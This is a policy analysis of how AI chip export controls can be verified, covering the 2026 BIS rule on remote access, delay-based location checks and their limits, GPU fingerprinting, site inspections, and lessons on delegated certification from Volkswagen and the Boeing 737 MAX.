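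The rule that Volkswagen broke was a performance standard, so the case does not simply show a technology mandate failing. But regulators measured performance at one moment, under conditions the maker could predict, and assumed the car would behave the same way for years. An inspector who checks only that a car has a catalytic converter relies on the same premises. A test has this weakness whenever the product can detect that it is being tested.

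Europe changed its testing more than the United States did. The European Commission was already developing a road test before the scandal because diesels there also emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. From September 2017, new models had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, divided between town, country and motorway, while portable instruments measured their emissions. The legal limit for diesels was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and the first version of the road test allowed 2.1 times that, or 168 milligrams. For new models from January 2020, the allowance fell to 1.5 times the limit, or 120 milligrams, with the excess meant to cover errors in the instruments. Europe also replaced its laboratory cycle with a more demanding one.

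A second European reform dealt with cars already on sale. Since September 2020, each member state has had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there the year before. The Commission can order recalls and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle. The road test still has limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, so a maker could in theory write software that detects when a car is within them. This would be riskier than detecting a laboratory test, because ordinary driving often falls within the same limits and anyone with portable instruments can repeat the road test.

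EPA kept its laboratory limits for cars and made the tests less predictable. A week after it exposed Volkswagen, it told car makers that, to look for defeat devices, it might test any vehicle under conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to meet. It did not publish the extra tests because software could be written to recognise them. Makers of heavy truck engines already faced on-road measurement under 1998 settlements over similar software.

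The Volkswagen case also suggests that a regulator can catch a manufacturer's cheating by testing only a few products in use. The university needed to test only two Volkswagens out of hundreds of thousands to expose the problem, because the company had put the same deception in all of them. If Nvidia shipped chips whose location check worked only during official tests, a few surprise tests on chips in ordinary data centres would probably reveal it. But a smuggler who tampers with his own 500 chips leaves everyone else's unchanged, so catching him requires readings from his chips.

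### A correctly located chip with a barred user

A location check meets the first premise fairly well and the second less well. An inspector with access to a chip can confirm that it gives a signed reply, though the doubts about security evaluation still apply. But the owner can later disconnect the chip or try to fake its replies.

The third premise is the bigger problem. Unlike segregated ballast, which keeps oil out of the water, a location check does nothing to keep a chip in place. A rule requiring location checks therefore makes it possible to measure conduct but does not remove the need to measure it.

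The fourth premise fails because a Chinese company doesn't need to possess a chip to use it. It can rent time on a chip in Malaysia over the internet, send its data and code there, and get a trained model back. The chip's location reports remain accurate while this happens. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a legal commentary, describes how demand for advanced chips moved from China to neighbouring countries as US controls tightened, and how data centres there supplied Chinese customers remotely. When Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, proposed a bill on remote access, he called the cloud "a real tool to sidestep" the controls on physical exports, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

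The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, citing Nikkei Asia). Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025. Both shares are uncertain and they have different denominators, but renting appears to be roughly as large a route as smuggling, and even a perfect location check on every chip would not prevent it.

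Fleet Intelligence, the tracking software that Nvidia will require some foreign cloud customers to run, has the same limit. It verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that BIS can audit them, according to the news agency IANS. This would help BIS find a missing server, but finding a barred customer would require knowing who is logged in to a server that isn't missing.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

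The Commerce Department addressed renting in an interim rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November, the publication date given in BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. It applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. This section calls them barred companies.

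Exporters of advanced chips or servers now need a licence if they know that the equipment is going to a data centre that gives barred companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, that is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* divides the threshold by this figure and gets 758 H100s. For the newer B200 the number is 334, and five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks exceed the threshold.

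The threshold counts all the computing power that barred companies can use at one data centre or across "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites connected to operate as a single pool, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing one cluster between two buildings. The rule also covers indirect access. If a Singaporean company with no Chinese owner rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company, the exporter may still need a licence.

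An exporter can't avoid the rule by not asking questions, because BIS expects it to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, the law presumes that the exporter knows of the forbidden use, unless the exporter can resolve the doubt before the sale. Chip sellers therefore have a role like that of shipyards and insurers in the tanker case, because a data centre that wants new chips needs the agreement of a firm with more to lose.

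The rule goes further than the tanker treaty by covering how equipment is used after the sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips installed abroad can need authorisation if their use changes. A Malaysian operator that bought 2,000 H100s for local customers would need permission before renting 800 of them to a Chinese company. Data centres that already served barred companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, or until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

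BIS also reinterpreted an older rule. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, which many companies took to mean the buyer or recipient. BIS now says the phrase has always included a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The two tests cover different arrangements. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s, which is below the new threshold. If the data centre has 1,000 chips, the company uses 70% of them and the older rule applies. If it has 2,000, the company uses 35% and, as worded, neither test applies.

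That leaves some room for legal renting. A company that kept 757 H100s running for a year at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. A company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers, because the rule measures access at a data centre or a linked group, not a customer's worldwide total. BIS might therefore have to use its power to notify particular exporters that they need a licence. The rule's threshold is still much stricter than the one in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

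The new control does not cover chips inside the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company that lost access in Malaysia could therefore try to rent chips in the United States, unless another rule or the cloud provider's own policy prevented it.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing power, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over remote access. The House passed that bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. A court might accept that BIS can attach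 conditions to the hardware and still reject a direct control on the service. The first power would be enough for new sales, but controlling older data centres that need nothing more from an American supplier depends more on the second.

### What an inspector in a data centre can see

An inspector who visits the Malaysian operator can count the chips, read their serial numbers and check that the required firmware is running. Electricity meters would show how heavily the chips are being used. None of this identifies the customer, because a Chinese company's training run and a Malaysian university's can use the same servers, software and amount of power. Even full access to the code might not show whether the work is forbidden, since that often depends on who ordered it, which isn't part of the computation.

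An exemption in the November rule depends on a fine distinction between uses of computing power. The new licence requirement does not apply to computing power used exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content for users, as online shops and social media do. Systems that generate new content don't qualify, but the same chips can rank videos at one time and train a language model at another. The exporter or data centre qualifies by filing a report with BIS. An inspector who found a recommender system running on the day of a visit could not tell from that what the chips did at other times, just as laboratory tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars did not show what the cars emitted on the road.

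So the rule has to rely on contracts, ownership documents and the data centre's checks on its customers. These records can work well when a customer is open about its ownership, but they work less well when a shell company names a false owner, particularly if the operator earns money by not looking closely. The presumption of knowledge penalises missing information, but an exporter that receives complete and plausible false records may have no reason to doubt them. Chip features could add some independent evidence if they recorded how much work each customer's account ran, although they would not show who controlled the account.

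### Which aims inspection can serve

The aims people have for AI chip rules differ mainly on the third and fourth premises. The table assumes that the feature has passed a proper security evaluation.

| Aim | Feature to inspect | Where the argument is weakest | Is inspection enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a country only chips below a stated speed | The chip's own performance | Buyers can combine more of the slower chips | Yes, for the speed of each chip |
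| Give every chip an identity that others can verify | Secret key and signed start-up | An owner may extract the key | Mostly, with later spot checks |
| Stop buyers from combining small purchases into one large cluster | A limit on fast links between chips | Training over slower networks may improve | Possibly, if someone builds a reliable limit |
| Keep chips out of listed countries | Location check | The check reports a move but does not prevent it | No: someone must read the reports |
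| Keep barred companies from using chips | None at present | They can rent chips in lawful places | No: someone must check customers and use |
| Limit the size of a training run | Meter | The developer may divide the run between chips or sites | No: someone must collect and add up the readings |

The first aim is the easiest case because the rule concerns a property of the chip. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed once, and a later owner can do little to raise it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, covers US sales of H200-class chips to China and makes independent testing of the chip in the United States a condition of approval. It also requires separate checks on customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, since no test of the chip could show who would use it.

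A limit on links between chips would be the closest equivalent to segregated ballast. If it worked, a regulator wouldn't need to know what each small group of chips was doing. But the regulator would have to keep testing the fourth premise, because developers may learn to train large models over slow connections.

Chips could require an operating licence and slow down when it lapses. If the issuer renewed licences only after an audit, this could replace some location monitoring, because a smuggled chip would stop being useful within months. It would not help with renting unless the issuer also investigated the customers, since a chip in a lawful data centre would keep its licence whoever used it.

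Only features that restrain the chip could make inspection sufficient, and these are the least mature and most disputed. Under the mechanisms the Chip Security Act favours, such as audits and location replies, an inspection shows only that a chip was in place on one day or that it can report its position. Commerce would have to keep checking where the chip is for the rest of its life.

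## Measuring where chips are in use

The leading proposal for tracking a chip after its sale is the delay-based location check, also called ping-based location verification, which times a chip's signed reply to a trusted server. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argued for this method in 2024 and compared it with two more familiar ones. GPS can locate a device to within 3 to 100 metres, but faking its signals costs only about $200, and they may not get through a data centre's walls. Phone masts and wi-fi routers can locate a device in a city to within about 50 to 500 metres, but they are also insecure, and the chip would typically need an antenna. A delay-based check is accurate only to within roughly 10 to 1,000 km, but it is much harder to fake and probably needs no new hardware.

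An internet address is weak evidence of a chip's location. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips by reading unprotected monitoring software at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. Shipping B300s to China requires a US licence. Lava cautioned that the hardware could be elsewhere, with a proxy routing its traffic through China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*.

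### From a delay to a distance

The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and uses the matching public key to check the signature.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be new each time. Otherwise the owner could record one reply, move the chip and leave another computer behind to replay the recording.

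If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the signal can't have covered more than v·t in total. Half of that was the way back, so the distance d to the chip is limited to:

d ≤ v·t/2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the limit is 1,500 km. The vacuum limit is safer because no signal can travel faster. The fibre limit is tighter, but it assumes that the owner has no faster connection, such as a microwave link, which carries signals through the air at nearly the vacuum speed.

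Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia, and the reply takes 10 ms. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland, whichever speed the regulator uses. But Jakarta and southern Thailand are within 1,000 km of Singapore, so the reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia. Proving that would take a closer landmark, such as a server in Kuala Lumpur. If that server got a reply within 1 ms, the chip would be within 100 km at fibre speed, and all the land inside that circle is Malaysian.

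When checking for smuggling, showing that a chip is not in China matters more than confirming that it is in Malaysia. CNAS (2025) recommended software that would let an owner prove that a chip is not in China, and the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act has a similar aim.

Slower replies narrow down a chip's location less. A 15 ms reply to Singapore places the chip within 1,500 km at fibre speed, which excludes Hainan, but within 2,250 km at vacuum speed, which doesn't. At 30 ms, Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, can't be ruled out at either speed, even if the chip is in Kuala Lumpur on a bad connection.

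A regulator could get smaller circles by assuming the speed that internet traffic usually achieves, which is lower than the speed of light in fibre because cables take detours and messages wait in queues. IAPS notes, however, that an owner could use dark fibre, a private cable without other people's traffic, to get replies back faster than the regulator expects. The chip could then be outside the calculated circle.

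The time a chip takes to sign its reply also counts as travel time. If signing takes 2 ms, it adds 200 km to the distance bound at fibre speed. The landmark could subtract a typical signing time, but then an owner who signed faster could make the chip appear closer than it is.

### What the owner can fake

An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. Added delay increases t, so it can only widen the circle. A smuggler in Shenzhen can't use delay to make a chip appear to be near Singapore, but he can widen the circle until it covers most of the world. Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that a long delay is therefore no evidence that a chip is outside a forbidden region.

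AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests treating a suspiciously wide location estimate as a sign of tampering. That seems right as long as it leads to a further check and not straight to a penalty. In practice, the owner would have to produce a fast reply from time to time or explain why the chip can't give one.

The bound applies to whatever device signed the reply, so the check depends on how well the chip's secret key is protected. If someone extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen and copied it to a cheap computer in Malaysia, that computer could pass every check while the chip trained models in China. Relaying messages through Malaysia without extracting the key would not work, because each message would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

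James Petrie, a compute-security researcher, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and is very small and difficult to remove. But *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that ion beams or laser microscopes might extract a key. Since each chip has its own key, extracting one would let a smuggler fake the location of only that chip, so the smuggler would need a method cheap enough to repeat.

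### Tests on real chips

The H100 demonstration that Transformer reported used ordinary Google Cloud Run servers as landmarks, which suggests that a regulator could rent landmarks rather than build them. Transformer did not give the number of chips, the distances or the error rate, so the demonstration is evidence that an H100 can take part in such a check, but little evidence of how accurate the check is. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, also cites working prototypes on Nvidia chips without giving results.

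Nvidia had its own chip location software by December 2025. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the company had shown it privately. The software uses the security functions already in Nvidia's chips and estimates location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips, as an optional update.

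The most detailed published measurements come from Alpay and Alpay, who tested graphics processors (GPUs) rented over the internet. They timed replies from the host computer, not signed replies from the chip, so their results reflect the network's limits but not the chip's own delay.

| Run | Reference computers | Tightest circle | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine said to be in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | All except Reykjavik |
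| Machine with a B200 | 169 | 79 km | All 11 |
| Machine with a V100 | 167 | 298 km | All 11 |

In the Sofia run, Alpay and Alpay measured delays from the rented machine to the reference computers. They used a type of message that network equipment treats as low priority, which made the delays longer and the circle very wide. For the other two runs, they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices with published positions, to time connections from those devices to the rented machine. The device nearest the B200 got a reply in 0.79 ms, which accounts for the 79 km circle. Combining the measurements put the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and the V100 within 270 km.

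One of the 169 devices in the B200 run recorded a reply in under a millisecond even though its registered position was far away. That is physically impossible, so Alpay and Alpay concluded that the registered position was wrong and discarded the result. A regulator would need to control its landmarks and be sure of their positions, since a smuggler who could move or corrupt one might be able to fake a chip's location.

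Nobody in these tests was trying to cheat. A dishonest host could also have answered from the expected location on behalf of a GPU somewhere else. Alpay and Alpay propose to prevent this by linking the location measurement to a fingerprint of the chip, but they measured location and fingerprint separately.

### Fingerprints as a replacement for keys

GPU fingerprinting uses small manufacturing differences to tell apart chips of the same model. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used slight differences in the speed of GPU execution units to distinguish seemingly identical devices through a web browser. Tee and Happel adapted the idea to location checks, because a fingerprint could confirm a chip's identity even if someone had extracted its key.

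In their scheme, the chip runs a short program many times before it is sold, each time with a different starting number, or seed, and someone records the results. Later, a landmark sends one of those seeds, and the chip must rerun the program and return a matching result. The program makes the chip's many processing units race to read and increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies slightly from chip to chip. The seed changes which threads compete and how long each waits, so the owner can't reuse an old answer.

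Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every chip, or 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the reference and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100% (98.5% to 100%). Another test on eight chips and 16 seeds confirmed that different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

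These results are promising, but the experiment was small, and picking the right chip out of 24 is much easier than distinguishing it from millions. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they haven't established whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes and ageing, or whether an attacker could simulate it. They tested only whether they could identify the chips, and did not try to locate them.

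Timing may be the hardest problem. Each fingerprinting run took about 2.9 seconds, far longer than a 10 ms round trip. An owner who made the program run just 1% faster would save 29 ms, enough at fibre speed to hide an extra 2,900 km, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. For now, fingerprinting looks more useful to an inspector standing next to the machine, where a three-second delay wouldn't matter.

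### Chips that don't reply

Most chip smuggling occurs in transit, according to Transformer. Chips in crates can't respond to delay-based checks, so these checks provide little information during shipping and storage, as Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 IAPS report. The first sign of a diversion may be that a chip never comes online at its destination.

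A rule would therefore need a deadline for the first reply. A deadline of 90 days after shipment would give a shell company three months to sell the chips and dissolve before anyone noticed. A two-week deadline would catch the company sooner, but would also flag every honest buyer whose building wasn't ready. One compromise would be a short deadline that could be extended after an inspection of the unopened crates.

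Chips also go offline after they have been in use, because they break or operators keep them as spares. A dishonest owner could report 50 chips as broken and sell them, so someone would have to see the remains or get proof that the chips were destroyed. Some data centres are never connected to the internet, usually for security reasons. CAIS Action Fund suggests that these sites comply through periodic audits, which are probably the only workable option.

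Chips that are where their owners say they are will also fail some checks. Heavy network traffic or a change of route can slow a reply, and IAPS treats a change in a chip's usual delay as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the chip has moved. The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* points out that a fixed allowance for congestion doesn't solve the problem, because congestion varies with traffic.

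Repeating the check works better. Delay can only widen the circle, so the landmark can ignore every reply except the fastest. If one reply in ten is slow at random, the chance that five in a row are slow is one in 100,000. But a damaged undersea cable could slow every reply from a region for weeks. Comparing chips at the same site would then help, because a cable fault affects all of them, while removing one rack affects only the chips in that rack.

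Even a fairly accurate check could produce many false alarms, because most chips are probably where they should be. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 chips have been smuggled to China, and that the check flags 95% of those and 1% of the others. It would flag 950 smuggled chips and 990 of the others, so about half of the alarms would be false. The check would still be very useful to investigators, who would have fewer than 2,000 chips to look for instead of 100,000, but it would be a poor basis for automatic penalties.

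### Inspections, video and declarations

The other ways to check a chip's location rely more on people. The table compares them with the delay-based check.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | A device with the chip's key is within a certain distance | Offline chips and extracted keys |
| Site inspection | The chips are in the building on the day of the visit | Cost, advance notice and replicas |
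| Remote video | The operator has what look like the right machines | Staged or artificial footage |
| Owner's declaration | The owner claims to have all the chips | A dishonest or careless owner |

A site inspector can check spares, crates and disconnected machines that a landmark can't reach. The obvious procedure, counting the servers and comparing their serial numbers with the export records, can fail if the servers are fake. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research institute BISI, describes how smugglers can pass an inspection with non-working replicas while the real chips are somewhere else.

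An inspector could detect simple replicas by picking servers at random, switching them on and having each chip sign a new random number. Connecting the inspector's own computer directly to the server would also rule out a distant chip replying through the network. A more elaborate replica might contain a key extracted from a real chip, so a fingerprint test would be a useful second check if the technique proves reliable.

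The visits should also be unannounced. With a week's notice, an operator could install replicas or fly the real chips back for the day. Surprise visits are possible only if the sales contract gives inspectors access and the host country lets them in. The timing also has to be unpredictable, because an operator who knew the next visit was a year away could sell the chips the day after an inspection. Nvidia has promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, but the deterrent effect will depend partly on whether customers know when to expect the checks.

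In a remote video inspection, an auditor watches while someone walks around the site with a camera. Avellar considers this easier to manipulate than a visit, for example with AI-generated video, but says it takes fewer resources. The auditor could make the video harder to fake by asking the operator to unplug a particular server and checking that its replies to the landmark stop. That would link the video to the chips, but it still wouldn't expose a good decoy.

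An owner's declaration costs the least but provides no independent evidence. It is most useful from a company with a lot to lose, and the Chip Security Act would roughly limit declarations to such companies. A false declaration may also be easier to prosecute than a failure to notice missing chips.

### Costs and the best combination

Avellar suggests using delay-based checks first, then sending inspectors or asking for video when something looks wrong. Two 2026 studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) support a similar combination. One, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, examines how far location verification can improve export control enforcement and identifies ping-based checks and physical inspections as the two best methods. The companion study compares the costs and benefits of these methods and finds ping-based checks more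 cost-effective. It concludes that the most effective system would probably combine ping-based checks with a small number of physical inspections.

The cost of landmarks helps explain the ranking. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The servers could check every connected chip every day. If an inspection abroad also cost $25,000, an illustrative figure, the same money would pay for only 100 to 500 site visits a year. At the top of the range, the servers would cost $125 a year per chip for 100,000 chips, or $12.50 for a million.

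IAPS's 2024 estimate of under $1 million for a software-only system includes several years of maintenance. At $25,000 per server per year, $1 million would pay for ten servers for four years, so IAPS's estimate may assume only a few landmarks near restricted countries, or cheap shared servers like those in the H100 demonstration. Either way, the servers are unlikely to be the main expense. Following up alarms could easily cost more, especially if many are false.

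Inspections are still useful because more frequent pings would not reveal a decoy. A computer with an extracted key would pass a daily check as easily as a monthly one. Some inspectors should visit randomly chosen sites whose chips have always replied on time, because inspections prompted only by alarms would miss a smuggler with a good decoy. If 5% of such sites relied on decoys, 59 visits would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the same sampling formula that applies to faulty chips.

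### The dispute over feasibility

The chip industry has had doubts about feasibility since at least July 2025, when two trade groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and TechNet, asked Congress for a full technical review before it legislated. In March 2026 the SIA, whose members include Nvidia, went further and called the Chip Security Act's requirements potentially infeasible, according to the news site Infobae.

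Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia took a different view in private. He told MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Infobae, that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment and has not confirmed his account.

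The public record makes Foster's account plausible and strongly suggests that Nvidia's chips can report a location. Independent technical experts judged his proposal feasible in May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, which also cited two sources who said that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips in a similar way. Around the same time, Nvidia acknowledged that it could develop a system to transmit limited data, including location, according to AI Frontiers. Its Fleet Intelligence software now covers more than 100,000 chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026).

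The industry's objection is much stronger as a claim that nobody has shown the check works against a hostile owner. Alphabet has no reason to deceive itself about its own chips, and the other published examples also involve owners who cooperate. The evidence about Nvidia also doesn't show that AMD and other designers could do the same on their chips within a year.

A public trial could settle much of this. The Commerce Department could give independent teams chips from each major designer, let them secretly move some, and pay them for every moved chip that still passed the check. The department could then estimate the cost of cheating, and use the chips that hadn't moved to measure the rate of false alarms.

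## Who does the checking

Someone has to run the landmark servers, visit the data centres and decide whether a chip that has stopped responding is broken or missing. For Nvidia's chips, much of this work now falls to Nvidia, which earns money from every sale. Regulators of cars, ships and aircraft have also had to decide how much checking to leave to the manufacturer.

### Four forms of certification

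Under self-certification, the producer decides whether its own product complies. American car makers do this for federal safety standards, and the government tests some of the cars afterwards. Under delegated certification, the government authorises some of the producer's employees to approve products on its behalf. Under third-party certification, a separate organisation decides, such as a ship classification society or a Common Criteria laboratory, which the producer usually chooses and pays. Under direct inspection, government employees do the checking, as they do in US meat plants.

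| Form | Independence from the producer | Access to technical knowledge | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | None | Best | Lowest, if it tests few products afterwards |
| Delegated certification | Low, unless the law protects the employees | Nearly as good | Low, but it needs skilled supervisors |
| Third-party certification | Depends on who chooses and pays the certifier | Varies | Low, because the producer usually pays |
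| Direct inspection | Highest, though officials can face political pressure | Often the weakest | Highest |

The people who best understand how a chip stores its keys work for its designer, so a regulator that wants independent checkers usually has to accept ones who know less about the chip. The Chip Security Act leaves the Commerce Department considerable choice over who does the checking. The company declarations it would accept are a form of self-certification, while the seller, an outside firm or the government could carry out a site audit.

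Hiring an outside firm is a weaker compromise than it looks, because a company that hires its auditor can also replace it. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment with 473 factories there, published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to about half the factories, paid those auditors from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of the measurements.

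Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came only from changing how auditors were paid. Still, it suggests that hiring an outside auditor achieves little if the auditor depends on the company for its next contract.

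### BIS's inspectors abroad

BIS inspects foreign buyers through end-use checks, in which an officer visits the buyer before or after a shipment. In recent years it has completed somewhat more than 1,000 a year, covering every kind of controlled product from machine tools to aircraft parts. In 2024 BIS had roughly 600 employees. About a dozen were export control officers stationed abroad, and one of them covered all of South-East Asia and Australia.

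Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million the year before. That budget also pays for licensing and domestic investigations, so only part of it goes to checks abroad. BIS may have added officers since 2024, but it would need many more to inspect data centres regularly. An officer who visited two sites a week and did nothing else would inspect about 100 a year.

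The Congressional Budget Office expected the Chip Security Act to add only ten employees to BIS, so other people would have to do most of the checking. Those ten would also need a range of skills, since almost any officer could count servers and compare serial numbers, but few could judge whether an owner had faked a chip's signed replies.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation is a useful test of delegation in a concentrated industry because Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people in total. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

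The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the MAX in 2017, relying heavily on Boeing's own staff. Since 2009 Boeing had run a unit of employees who reviewed designs and test results and could declare, on the FAA's behalf, that part of an aircraft met the rules. Boeing selected these employees and they reported to its managers, whereas under an earlier system the FAA had appointed such engineers and they had reported to FAA staff. The unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45 staff.

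The FAA's acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than anyone in government.

Boeing added MCAS because the 737 MAX's large engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was originally designed to work only at high speed and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, and could activate again if that sensor's reading stayed high.

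Several official investigations examined why the FAA had missed the danger. In October 2019 a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators concluded that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments and knew too little about the software to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the 2016 change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but its key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they did not.

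The House Transportation Committee's report, also from 2020, cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure" while acting for the FAA. It also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, while federal guidance assumed about four. Boeing did not give the FAA the result. In January 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them.

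Not every investigation blamed delegation. In January 2020, a committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Department concluded that the system was sound and warned against dismantling it. The FAA's own staff also made a serious misjudgement. After the first crash, they estimated that without a fix the MAX might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, yet the FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. More government inspectors might not have prevented the second crash. The most convincing criticism is the narrower one that Boeing made the software much more powerful late in the process and nobody outside the company reviewed the whole new version.

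Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must approve each employee a manufacturer selects for its unit and assign advisers whom those employees can contact directly. Managers who interfere with the employees risk civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA cannot delegate decisions on critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

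The 2020 law has had mixed results so far. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under it found that Boeing had reorganised its unit and left managers fewer opportunities to retaliate, but that they could still do so through decisions on pay and layoffs. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The law addressed production faults like this much less directly than design approval. The FAA had itself issued the final airworthiness certificate for every new MAX since 2019, and it didn't let Boeing's unit share that work again until September 2025, in alternate weeks.

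### Which findings apply to chips

The late change to MCAS is probably the most useful warning for a chip regulator. A designer can update a location check's firmware many times after approval, and updates that each look minor could together have a large effect. If BIS delegated firmware reviews to Nvidia's engineers, it should at least require them to resubmit the whole check whenever an update changes what the check relies on, such as which key signs the reply.

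BIS would also face the FAA's supervision problem. Each FAA supervisor was responsible for about 33 Boeing employees, and the FAA had decades of experience with aircraft. BIS would start with far fewer people who understand chip security. It would still need such experts if it delegated the work, because it couldn't tell a good review from a poor one without them.

Boeing had a much stronger reason to avoid crashes than a chip designer has to avoid diversion. Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months, which cost Boeing around $20 billion, whereas a designer has already been paid in full for a chip that a distributor diverts. Crashes are also public. Two within five months exposed MCAS, but a faulty location check could pass smuggled chips for years without anyone noticing.

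Another difference is that no pilot was trying to defeat MCAS. A company that certifies its own location check has to anticipate what a determined smuggler might do, and its engineers may be too attached to their design to attack it thoroughly. These are stronger reasons for outside security testing than the Boeing case provides.

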